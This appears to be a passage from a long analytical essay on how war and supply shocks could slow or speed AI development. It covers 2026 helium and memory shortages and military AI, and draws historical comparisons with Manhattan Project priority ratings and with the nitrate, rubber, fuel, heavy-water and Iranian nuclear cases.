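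Taiwan was more exposed than the world average suggested. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea said it had enough helium to last through June, so its supply was probably not tested until July. That month China temporarily banned helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the shortage to end soon. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the United States had by then become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to those three markets.

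The helium shortage has not ended. In October, Washington classed helium as a critical material because of its role in chipmaking (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). In early November, about 30% of world supply was still cut off (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026), and the other non-reactive gases cost far more than helium.

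Epoch AI's main prediction has held up well. TSMC never stopped work, and it broke ground on another Arizona fab in December. The strong growth in AI chip sales through mid-2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because chips take 16 weeks to finish after leaving the fab. Those sold by the end of June had left the fab by early March, days after the war began. The autumn is a better test, and TSMC was still planning record spending then.

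### Who went short of memory

AI companies wanted more memory than factories could make, so there would have been a shortage even without the war. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips competes for production capacity with the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI chips displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

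AI buyers also placed their orders early. In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. Two months later Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%, with a further fall in 2027. The 2026 forecasts imply that total spending on phones will rise about 11%.

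The shortage affects cheap phones most. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The margin on a $150 phone is too small to absorb a jump in memory costs. Nvidia can absorb much larger increases. In an example from Epoch AI, it sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If the suppliers doubled their prices, Nvidia would still keep half of the sale price.

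AI builders have not had all the memory they wanted either. The International Energy Agency, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), lists memory among the constraints on data centres, along with chip packaging, power equipment and slow grid connections. But AI companies are still growing, though more slowly than they would like, while phone makers are shipping fewer devices than last year. If plentiful memory would have let the computing power of new AI chips triple in a year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the industry would be about two and a half months behind after that year. The threefold figure is invented, since nobody knows how much of the slowdown memory caused.

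AI companies can take memory from phones only once. If they already have half of the world's capacity, the other half allows one more doubling, which takes about nine months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Chips that do more arithmetic per gigabyte would extend that a little. After that, AI can grow only as fast as new memory factories open.

### When outbidding stops working

In both shocks, AI got supplies first because it was the most profitable use and there were many other buyers to outbid. A much deeper shortage could remove both advantages. A rough way to check whether a shortage is that deep is to compare the share of an input that AI needs with the share that would still be available.

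| Input and disruption | Share needed | Share left | Would priority be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium, Hormuz closure | 24%, for all chipmaking | About 70% | Yes |
| Taiwan's electricity, blockade war game | 8%, for TSMC | As little as 20% | On paper |
| Advanced processor wafers, loss of TSMC | 12%, for AI in 2025 | About 10% | Almost, if designers could switch fabs |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips, loss of Taiwan | Over 90%, for AI | Very little | No |

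Packaging is the clearest case because AI companies have almost no other users to outbid. Higher bids would raise the price of everything and affect which AI company got the limited supply, but they wouldn't increase the number of chips.

In the electricity row, the problem is instead who gets priority. TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, so a fifth of the normal supply would be enough to run its fabs if no one else had a stronger claim to it. But in the war game described earlier, all manufacturing stops at that level. A government rationing power for survival would put water, hospitals, food and the armed forces first, even if chipmakers offered to pay more.

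Governments can also keep suppliers out of the market. China's helium ban came when supply was down by about a third, and TSMC coped partly because an ally had helium to sell and ships could still reach Taiwan. A blockade would stop those ships. The Gulf war is therefore good evidence about the effects of expensive inputs, but not about the effects of a complete cutoff. In a cutoff, AI would get priority only if a government ordered it, as the US might under the Defense Production Act.

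### War as a customer for military AI

Wars also create demand for AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) covers wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly, including civil and proxy wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and likely that arms racing between the great powers will intensify as a result. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely.

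Kempkey and colleagues' main evidence for faster development is the war in Ukraine, which they say has cut development cycles from years to months. Both sides have used the war to improve AI-assisted targeting and drones that can steer themselves when the enemy jams their signals. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise a target in the last part of the flight. Fully autonomous swarms have not appeared yet.

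China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. Iran designed the Shahed, and Kempkey and colleagues describe how it applied lessons from the drone's use in Ukraine to later systems. The drones that hit Amazon's data centres were also Shaheds, so fighting in Ukraine may have helped make the Gulf strikes more effective.

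The argument that faster weapons development leads to a great-power war is weaker. Kempkey and colleagues cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks "arms race" is the wrong term because AI is a general technology and military spending on it is growing far more slowly than military spending did in past arms races. Much of the investment in autonomous weapons might have happened without the war in Ukraine. If cheap drones mainly help defenders, as they seem to when tanks attack in the open, their spread could make war between great powers less likely. But the United States and China are established rivals, and arms races have been most dangerous between such rivals.

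Battlefield AI has little direct effect on the race to advanced AI. The computer in a Lancet drone is a small module rather than a data-centre accelerator, so a country could build many drones without noticeably reducing the supply of frontier chips. Armed forces have also begun to use larger models. Kahn cites reports that the American military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran.

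Military spending on computing is still small by the industry's standards. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth $9 billion. AWS alone takes in that much revenue in under three weeks. Military orders cannot have added much to a build-out that already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though a war between great powers could quickly change that.

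War may change how carefully governments use AI more than how much of it they buy. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies short of time and people will field AI systems before testing them properly, and give them jobs that humans used to do. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. It depends on how much performance a system loses by being made safer, and commanders have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons.

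## The atomic bomb projects and the wartime competition for materials at home

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to compete with the rest of the war effort for copper, machine tools and skilled workers. It still tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after the Army took it on. Shortages probably delayed one of its plants by several months, but the war also gave the project money and powers it could hardly have had in peacetime. Several other countries studied the bomb in those years, but only the United States built one before the war ended, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history.

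### How priority ratings worked

From January 1942 the War Production Board told American factories which orders to fill first. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the bomb project, explained the system in an internal history. The authorities gave each war programme a priority rating, and its buyers wrote the rating on their purchase orders. Manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rank. The highest rating was AAA, followed by AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3.

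Other controls worked alongside the ratings. Each agency forecast its needs for steel, copper and aluminium every quarter, and the board gave it a share. Machine tools had a separate ranking, with three-quarters of production going to the armed forces. The board also froze the schedules of some critical products, because constant queue-jumping was reducing output. When two urgent orders clashed, the board could direct the factory to make one first.

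### From AA-3 to AAA

President Roosevelt wanted the bomb to come before every other war programme, but the project started with AA-3, the ordinary priority rating for wartime construction, partly because a higher one would have attracted attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also barred construction projects from using AA-1, which they kept for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane aviation fuel.

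That summer, poor coordination between the scientists and the Army made it harder to get a better priority rating, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Colonel James Marshall, the Army officer in charge, also put off buying the main production site in Tennessee. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves in charge of the whole project, and he acted on both problems within two days. Cook (2019), in *don wilson gets the groves treatment*, quotes an account in which Groves pushed aside a draft request for AAA priority and wrote a letter to himself for Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign. Groves later recalled that Nelson refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the board would not cooperate.

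The letter Nelson signed made the project the only programme that could give an AAA rating to anything it could not otherwise get in time.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | The project gets a basic rating of AA-3 |
| 26 September 1942 | It can issue AAA ratings for individual orders |
| 12 February 1943 | It can also issue AA-1 and AA-2X ratings for individual orders |
| 22 March 1943 | Its basic rating rises to AA-2X |
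| 1 July 1944 | Its basic rating rises to AA-1 |

The rise in priority rating from AA-3 to AA-1 mostly kept the project level with other construction projects. The Manhattan District notes that each increase came when other projects received the same one. The project's advantage was its power to move individual orders to the front of the queue.

A $5 million order placed with General Electric shows why it needed that power. In early 1943 more than 80% of the orders at the five factories involved were rated AA-1, so the company could not schedule the work at AA-3. An AAA rating would have solved the problem, but it would have displaced more other work than necessary. Groves expected another $20 million of such orders within months and asked for the power to issue ratings between AA-3 and AAA. The Army agreed five days later.

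The project issued AAA ratings for just over $77 million of goods between October 1942 and March 1946, equal to about 3.5% of the $2.2 billion it had spent by the end of the war. Yet for five months from October 1944, it accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA orders in the country, almost twice as much as the rest of the Army. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, described the AAA rating as a turning point in a 1965 interview, which he began by admitting that he remembered very little.

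### What the shortages delayed

Once the project had its special powers, it seldom had trouble getting raw metal. Its designs changed so often that it could not forecast its needs accurately, and it kept asking for emergency allotments of some metals while returning others. But the Manhattan District says it always got the steel, copper and aluminium it needed. Manufactured parts were harder to get, because only a few companies could make them and other programmes wanted the same machinists.

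The best-documented delay was in pumps for K-25, a plant in Tennessee that forced uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers to separate uranium-235, the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Allis-Chalmers made the pumps in a government-owned factory that fell badly behind in 1943 and again in 1944. A fixed delivery schedule and AAA priority ratings did not solve the problem. In August 1944 the War Production Board ordered the company to move about 300 machinists from its main plant and set a new schedule for the remaining 4,880 pumps that ran until March 1945.

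This delay may have held up the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Jones (1985) writes in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, that designers settled the uranium bomb's design in February 1945 and expected a usable model by July, so a faster supply of uranium might have made it ready sooner. But the shortage of machinists explains only part of the delay, because engineers also struggled for years to manufacture K-25's barriers.

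Machine tools were another constraint. In early 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, needed 70 almost at once, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The project's staff heard that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at a Brewster factory on Long Island. They stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking the tools, had Army trucks waiting outside, and got all 70. Over the course of the war, the project obtained about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones.

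Other war programmes could still delay the bomb project. In January 1944 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, warned Nelson that recent publicity for landing craft and aviation fuel had begun to slow the project, and that the effect would become serious unless Nelson acted. Patterson also wrote that the project's own demands had not seriously hurt other programmes. He was arguing for more help at the time, so neither statement is neutral. By May 1945 only the bomb and certain aircraft carriers had the highest priority for workers, and the bomb came first if the two conflicted.

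The highest priority also caused trouble. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, more than 100 of the project's orders carried AAA ratings, and each contractor insisted its order was the most important in the war. The factory could not tell which to fill first until the project's Washington office took over its schedule, and for about a year that office controlled nearly everything the company made. The Manhattan District admitted that its contractors and scientists expected to get whatever they asked for, that many orders came at the last minute, and that this delayed other war work.

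The longest documented setback came from physics. In February 1944 the project's leaders told Roosevelt that they had a fair chance of producing a bomb late that year. In July they learned that plutonium from the large reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, would contain too much plutonium-240. This variety would set off the reaction too early in the gun design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. They abandoned that design and relied on implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The first test took place about eight months later than they had hoped.

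More copper would not have removed the plutonium-240, but plentiful resources did help the project recover, because they had let Los Alamos expand its work on implosion from the autumn of 1943. A poorer project might have put everything into the gun design, which seemed more certain to work. Implosion research had been short of experienced staff at first, partly because few scientists believed in it. Even with a working design, Los Alamos would have had to wait for plutonium, which it did not expect in quantity until May 1945.

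### Silver from the Treasury

The project avoided its worst copper shortage by borrowing silver. One of its methods for separating uranium used huge electromagnets, and winding their coils with copper would have taken metal from other programmes, especially artillery shell production. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had a great deal in storage. The project first asked for about 6,000 tons and eventually borrowed about 14,700. Inside Science reports that the metal would have made a cube 35 feet on each side. The Treasury got all of it back, though this took many years.

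The same volume of copper would have weighed about 12,500 tons. That was less than 1% of what American industry used in a year, but taking it would have hurt other urgent programmes. The Treasury was not using its silver, so borrowing it did almost no harm to the war effort.

### What the war gave the project

Money came much faster once the United States was at war. The government's first grant for uranium research, in 1940, was $6,000. In December 1941, days after Pearl Harbor, one laboratory received $400,000. In June 1942, Colonel James C. Marshall was ordered to find $15 million before leaving Washington, and he got it within a day from a general who was not allowed to ask what it was for. In the Nuclear Museum's *Colonel James C. Marshall’s Interview*, recorded in 1965, he recalled that nearly $2 billion followed in about 14 months, out of an Army construction fund of roughly $8 billion.

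These sums were far more than the scientists had asked for. A letter to Roosevelt that June estimated that factories for all four known methods of making bomb material would cost about $90 million. Marshall, who had just overseen a single TNT plant that cost $128 million, thought the estimate was crazy. By December the estimate for the whole project was about $400 million, according to Groves's memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025). The final cost was about 24 times the first estimate. Congress would probably have investigated long before then in peacetime, but during the war the project drew on a fund so large that few people noticed.

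The war also let a few people make decisions quickly. A Military Policy Committee of three officers and two scientists, one of them an alternate, oversaw the bomb's development and plans for its use, and Groves ran the work. Marshall could choose staff from anywhere in the Army. In 1944 the War Production Board ordered the power company serving Hanford to supply the site before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of the company's contracts, though no such emergency occurred.

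Much of the project's urgency came from a mistaken fear that Germany was ahead. The Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made until late 1944. A rival's imagined lead can therefore speed up a project as much as a real one.

Britain's later bomb gives a rough idea of how much the war sped up the American project. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later, although it already knew that a bomb would work and some of its scientists had helped build the American ones. The Americans took half as long without that knowledge. Postwar Britain was much poorer than the wartime United States, so wartime urgency accounts for only part of the difference.

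The United States could also afford the project more easily than any other country at war, and the bomb accounted for less than 1% of its war spending. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, notes that five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, that the economy grew by 52% between 1939 and 1944, and that no enemy bombed its factories. The United States was also the only country in the war where consumer spending rose.

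### Britain, Germany and Japan

British scientists were ahead in 1941, when they showed that a uranium bomb was practical. By the summer of 1942 the government had to decide whether to build production plants. The plants would have interfered with the production of munitions it needed immediately, and they would have been within range of German bombers. That July John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and that it should join the Americans while it still had something to offer. As Gosling describes, Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project's sites. The bomb probably arrived sooner as a result, but Britain lost its lead and tested its own bomb three years after the Soviet Union.

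Japan's project suffered more directly from shortages. Its scientists built several cyclotrons, machines for studying atomic nuclei, but Gosling writes that bomb research could not keep a high priority as supplies ran out. Scientists' doubts had already limited the project's ambitions. In 1943 a group of physicists advising the navy concluded that even the United States probably could not build a bomb during the war, and the navy gave more attention to radar.

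Historians disagree about why Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, never tried to build the factories for a bomb. Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, argued after the war that wartime conditions had made the necessary industrial effort impossible. That explanation also suited him, because it implied that German physicists had neither failed scientifically nor had to decide whether to give Hitler a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the German project, blamed scientific mistakes and Nazi interference in research. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose later argued that Heisenberg had greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed.

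Mark Walker, another historian of the project, gives more weight to a decision in early 1942. German Army officials, who still expected the war to end fairly soon, concluded that a bomb could not affect it and gave up control of the research. Researchers continued on a small scale, mainly trying to build a reactor, and later lost supplies of heavy water to Allied sabotage.

The evidence favours judgement over scarcity as the cause of Germany's decision not to make a serious attempt at a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled offering the physicists more money in June 1942 than they could use. Germany also spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, roughly $500 million at the time, so it could evidently pay for a large, uncertain weapons programme when its leaders believed in one. But a bomb programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost four times as much,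 and Germany would have had to build it under air attack, so scarcity might well have stopped a serious attempt later if Germany had made one.

The two explanations overlap, because the Germans' judgement was partly about cost. They knew that a bomb would need an enormous industrial effort, which put them off. The Americans started with an estimate that was far too low and kept paying as it rose. Their optimism about cost may have helped them as much as their greater wealth.

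### Where AI companies would stand in the queue

The Manhattan Project began with middling priority for materials and needed special powers to get them first. AI developers already get supplies first because they pay more than other buyers, and they also have money, staff and a strong sense of urgency. A war would therefore help American AI less than it helped the bomb project, and could still do as much harm.

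The Defense Production Act's ratings, which descend from the wartime system, might move AI companies back in the queue. Manufacturers must fill orders rated DX before those rated DO, and both before unrated commercial orders. An AI company buying chips or transformers for a data centre normally has no rating, so a radar manufacturer with a DO order would go first even if it paid less. To avoid this, the AI company would need the government to rate its orders too. American ratings also do not bind foreign manufacturers, so they could not move an order forward at TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea.

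If Washington gave AI the highest priority rating, the rating would help most with things that many industries use, such as electrical equipment and construction workers. It would help much less with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, where AI has few other users to displace. The Manhattan Project could take over a whole factory's output because most of that output had been going to someone else. AI developers with equal ratings would also compete with one another for the same parts, as the bomb project's contractors did at Thordarson, until the government chose among them.

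The closest equivalent to the Treasury's silver is the large stock of chips now used to rank posts and place advertisements. Lending them to an AI project would cost more than lending the silver did, because the chips already earn money for their owners.

China's position is closer to that of the wartime bomb projects. Its developers cannot get the best foreign chips simply by paying more, and its government already influences who gets scarce chips. A war could give a leading Chinese project more money and a larger share of the country's chips, much as the Second World War gave Groves more money and materials. But the Manhattan Project drew on the world's largest industrial economy, whereas Chinese fabs would lose access to foreign parts and servicing.

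In either country, AI's priority would depend on whether leaders expected it to matter before the war ended. The German Army gave up its bomb research because it thought a bomb would come too late, while Roosevelt gave the bomb top priority because he thought it might come in time. If leaders expected a war over Taiwan to last a year and superintelligence to take five, they would have good reason to send scarce engineers, electricity and chips to missiles and drones instead. If they thought superintelligence was only months away, they would be more likely to give AI top priority.

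## Projects cut off or attacked by an enemy, from German nitrates to Iran's centrifuges

The Manhattan Project lost materials only to other American war programmes, but other projects lost them to blockades, bombs or embargoes. Most slowed down at first, and a few ended up far larger than before. The outcome depended mainly on whether a tested substitute already existed and whether the enemy could keep attacking.

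### German nitrates after 1914

Explosives and fertiliser both need nitrogen in a chemically usable form. Before the First World War, much of it came from nitrate mined in Chile. Germany got about half its nitrogen from there in 1913, according to *Caveman Chemistry*, a popular book. In December 1914 the British navy destroyed the German squadron that had been helping nitrate ships get home. Germany's share of Chile's exports fell from 32.9% in 1913 to zero in 1915 and stayed at zero until the war ended, according to figures in 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

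The substitute had been in industrial production for barely a year. Fritz Haber had made ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen in his laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF had scaled up the process for a factory at Oppau, which opened in September 1913. In 1914 the factory made 20 tons of ammonia a day. At that rate, a year's output contained roughly 4% as much nitrogen as the Chilean nitrate Germany had bought in 1913.

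By late 1914 the army was short of ammunition, and the government gave ammonia the highest priority, according to BASF's company history page *1914*. Ammonia must be converted to nitric acid to make explosives, and Oppau was doing this on a large scale by May 1915. A year later BASF started building a much bigger plant at Leuna, in central Germany, beyond the range of French aircraft, and it delivered its first ammonia after 11 months. Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial* puts Germany's eventual capacity at 500,000 tons of ammonia a year and its actual output at about half that. Even if the true output was only half of that estimate, it had grown about seventeenfold in four years.

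While the plants were being built, Germany used other supplies, including nitrate that the army had captured at Antwerp and ammonia from coke ovens. These supplies were not enough, so farmers went without fertiliser, and harvests fell.

*The Nitrogen Industry* (1922) argues that without the new methods Germany and its allies would have suffered a "speedy and complete" defeat. It also describes how the Allies kept relying on Chilean nitrate because they could still get it. In 1918 German submarines were sinking the nitrate ships, and the Allies had to replace them with ships needed to carry food. The blockade therefore hastened a new industry in Germany, while the Allies still depended on shipments that could be attacked. But it did not leave Germany with more nitrogen than it would have had in peacetime.

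### American rubber after 1942

In early 1942 Japan captured nearly all of Southeast Asia's rubber plantations, cutting off 97% of the American rubber supply. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) calls this the most serious supply disruption that any enemy inflicted on the United States during the war. That April the country had 634,000 tons in stock, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

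Roosevelt asked three advisers, including James Conant of the Manhattan Project, for a plan. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) reported in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* that the United States had 578,000 tons of rubber in July 1942 and could expect to import another 53,000 by the end of 1943. Essential uses would take 842,000 tons, even with nothing for the tyres of private cars. The missing 211,000 tons had to come from unfinished synthetic rubber plants. The committee got a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and petrol rationing, both solely to save tyres, since the country had plenty of petrol.

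The table gives Field's figures for rubber use and stocks, in tons. The figures for output of GR-S, the main synthetic rubber, come from PSLC, a teaching site on polymers.

| Year | Rubber used, all kinds | GR-S made | Natural rubber left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 781,000 | – | – |
| 1942 | 394,000 | 3,700 | – |
| 1943 | 489,000 | 182,000 | 140,000 |
| 1944 | 711,000 | 670,000 | 94,000 |
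| 1945 | – | 756,000 | – |

In *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, Solo (1959) disputes the claim, common in histories, that this programme was a miracle. The committee had told the industry to make 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1943, which the committee considered the critical year, and the industry made 217,000. That was just enough to cover the 211,000-ton shortfall the committee had calculated. Solo credits events elsewhere with averting disaster, above all the Soviet victory at Stalingrad and the postponement of the invasion of France to 1944.

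Much of the shortfall resulted from decisions made before the war. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, lists them by date. In September 1940 officials warned Roosevelt that synthetic plants would take 18 months to build, and by November they had a plan for 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, thought the plan extravagant. He cancelled the whole programme in February 1941, then accepted a smaller one under pressure in May. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a plant for butadiene, the gas that makes up most of GR-S. Within five months the government had raised its target from 40,000 tons to 800,000.

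The first butadiene plant opened in February 1943 according to the timeline in Field's paper, or in April according to its text. If work had begun in November 1940 and taken the expected 18 months, the plant would have opened in May 1942. The hesitation therefore delayed the opening by nine to eleven months. After Pearl Harbor, the first plant took 14 to 16 months to build, so wartime urgency saved only two to four months.

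The choice of process caused further delay. Butadiene can be made from alcohol or petroleum. The alcohol route was simpler, and other countries had already used it, but the oil company that designed the programme preferred petroleum. The petroleum plants competed with aviation fuel production for ingredients, equipment and engineers. Alcohol plants produced more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943 and at their peak ran at about twice their rated capacity. Solo concludes that nearly all the resources spent on petroleum plants were wasted as far as the war was concerned.

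The success of synthetic rubber brought a shortage of natural rubber, because most products still needed some mixed in and aircraft tyres had to be made entirely of it. In 1944 unused synthetic rubber piled up while the stock of natural rubber ran down. Guayule, a desert shrub that yields natural rubber, might have helped, but it takes four years to mature. Congress paid for planting in March 1942, and farmers later ploughed most of the crop under.

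It is harder to say whether the shortage delayed the war itself. Field argues that the shortage helped make an invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible, because the armies would have needed about 83,000 tons more rubber than anyone could have found. The head of the government's rubber programmes said in November 1945 that no military operation had been held up for lack of rubber. Both may be right, since planners don't schedule operations they know they can't supply. Landing craft were also scarce in 1943, so rubber was at most one of several obstacles.

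Sources differ on whether rubber cost as much as the atomic bomb. NIST, the American standards institute, says it did. Field also reaches parity by adding $700 million for 51 plants to about $1.46 billion for two years of running them, which makes $2.16 billion. On construction alone, the rubber programme cost about a third as much as the bomb project. The rubber produced would have cost about $600 million at pre-war prices, and subtracting that from the total leaves a little over $1.5 billion, or 70% of the bomb's cost. Field estimates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million. Stockpiling was clearly the cheaper insurance, although the storage estimate rests on a single warehouse contract and the purchase would have meant importing more than an extra year's supply before Japan attacked.

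### German fuel in 1944

BASF built the Leuna plant to escape a blockade, and it became the largest of the plants that helped supply Germany during a later one. By 1944 Leuna was making liquid fuel from coal, and synthetic plants like it were Germany's only source of aviation petrol. Allied bombers began attacking these plants in May 1944.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) used captured company records to reconstruct how output changed, in tons a month.

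| 1944 | All synthetic plants | Aviation petrol from them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 310,000 | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | – |
| July | – | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

The first attack on Leuna, on 12 May, shut the plant down, but several thousand workers had part of it running again in about ten days. Bombers returned on 28 May, and by early July the plant was back at 75% of capacity. It restarted two days after a raid on 7 July and three days after another on 20 July. Only a run of raids from late July to early October kept it closed. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times in all, and it averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

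Repeated raids mattered so much because a plant could recover between them. Suppose each raid stops production and repairs restore an eighth of the plant's capacity each week, which is close to Leuna's recovery in June. A plant raided once a year loses four weeks of output and still averages 92% of capacity over the year. If it is raided every two weeks, it never exceeds a quarter of capacity and averages about 12%.

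By contrast, the survey found that bombing the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's supply, had no measurable effect on essential war production. A raid in August 1943 cut the factories' production to 35% of its earlier level by September. In October the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers on a second raid and did not return for four months. German officials scattered the industry over many sites, redesigned equipment to take other types of bearings where possible, and drew on stocks. The bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machine tools inside. Aircraft factories had so much spare capacity that Germany took delivery of more than twice as many aircraft in 1944, under heavy bombing, as in 1942.

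Fuel production had none of these advantages. Supplies had been tight throughout the war, stocks lasted six months, and a synthetic fuel plant is a huge installation, too interconnected to split among small buildings. As many as 350,000 men worked on repairs and underground replacements, but the war ended before they finished. The bombing also damaged industries it had not targeted. The same plants supplied nitrogen for explosives, and hydrogen and gas for making rubber, so monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to 20,000, and rubber output fell to a sixth of its peak. Lack of fuel cut pilot training, which weakened the air defences and made later raids easier.

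The survey worked for the American War Department, which had spent heavily on bombers, so its favourable verdict on bombing deserves some suspicion. But its verdict on ball bearings was unfavourable, and its fuel figures came from German records. The larger doubt is about the effort required. An air force that already controlled the sky needed 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs to keep this one plant mostly idle.

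### Heavy water from Norway

German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, for an experimental nuclear reactor. Almost all of it came from one hydroelectric plant at Vemork in Norway. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that concentrated it and destroyed about 500 kilograms, several months' output. The plant was working again within months, but American bombers attacked it in November and the Germans gave up on production there. When they tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

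Graphite could replace heavy water, and the American reactors used it, but German physicists had rejected it after testing material that was not pure enough. IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, also worked on making heavy water at Leuna. The last German reactor experiment, in early 1945, came close to a sustained chain reaction but had too little heavy water and uranium to reach it.

The raids therefore probably stopped Germany from having a working reactor. They did little to delay a German bomb, because the government had already decided in 1942 not to build the factories for one. Attacking a scarce input works best when it has only one source, as at Vemork, but even a completely successful attack may not change the outcome the attacker fears.

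### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and historians still disagree about whether the attack slowed or sped up Iraq's weapons effort.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It describes the earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized", according to USC Dornsife. In a piece quoted by the New Statesman, Braut-Hegghammer dates the new, well-funded organisation to September 1981, three months after the raid. The reactor was also poorly suited to making a bomb, because its design did not suit plutonium production, international inspectors visited it, and the French government had promised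 to shut it down if it found signs of military use.

But Braut-Hegghammer also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a similar finding from the official American inquiry into Iraq's weapons, that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s. Iraq's main method used giant electromagnets, like those the Manhattan Project had wound with Treasury silver. In 1991, after ten years and very large sums, Iraq was close to building a bomb but had not built one.

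Israel's 1981 raid seems more likely to have provoked Iraq than to have delayed its programme, because there was little to delay at the time. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Arms Control Wonk also quotes, thinks the raid may have hastened the programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed saved Israel from the consequences, but nobody could have foreseen them in 1981. Israel also bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, but Syria did not rebuild it or, as far as anyone has found, start a larger programme.

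### Iran's centrifuges

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Around 2009, a computer worm later named Stuxnet got into the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers generally attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

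Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and the number operating fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. American officials privately estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, but the direct damage cannot account for that. If 1,100 of 4,900 machines had stood idle for a year, Iran would have lost less than three months' production. The delay could have been as long as the officials estimated only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. That is possible, since its engineers did not know for months why their machines were failing. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who reviewed the inspection data in 2013, argued that the effect was small and that Iran may have ended up running its plants better. Monthly output of enriched uranium was higher at the end of 2010 than before the attack.

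A later act of sabotage had a clearer political effect. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, higher than it ever had before and far above what power stations need.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material. That month Israel, and then the United States, bombed Natanz, the underground plant at Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Estimates of how long the bombing delayed Iran's program varied widely.

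| Source, June and July 2025 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Early American military intelligence assessment, leaked | A few months |
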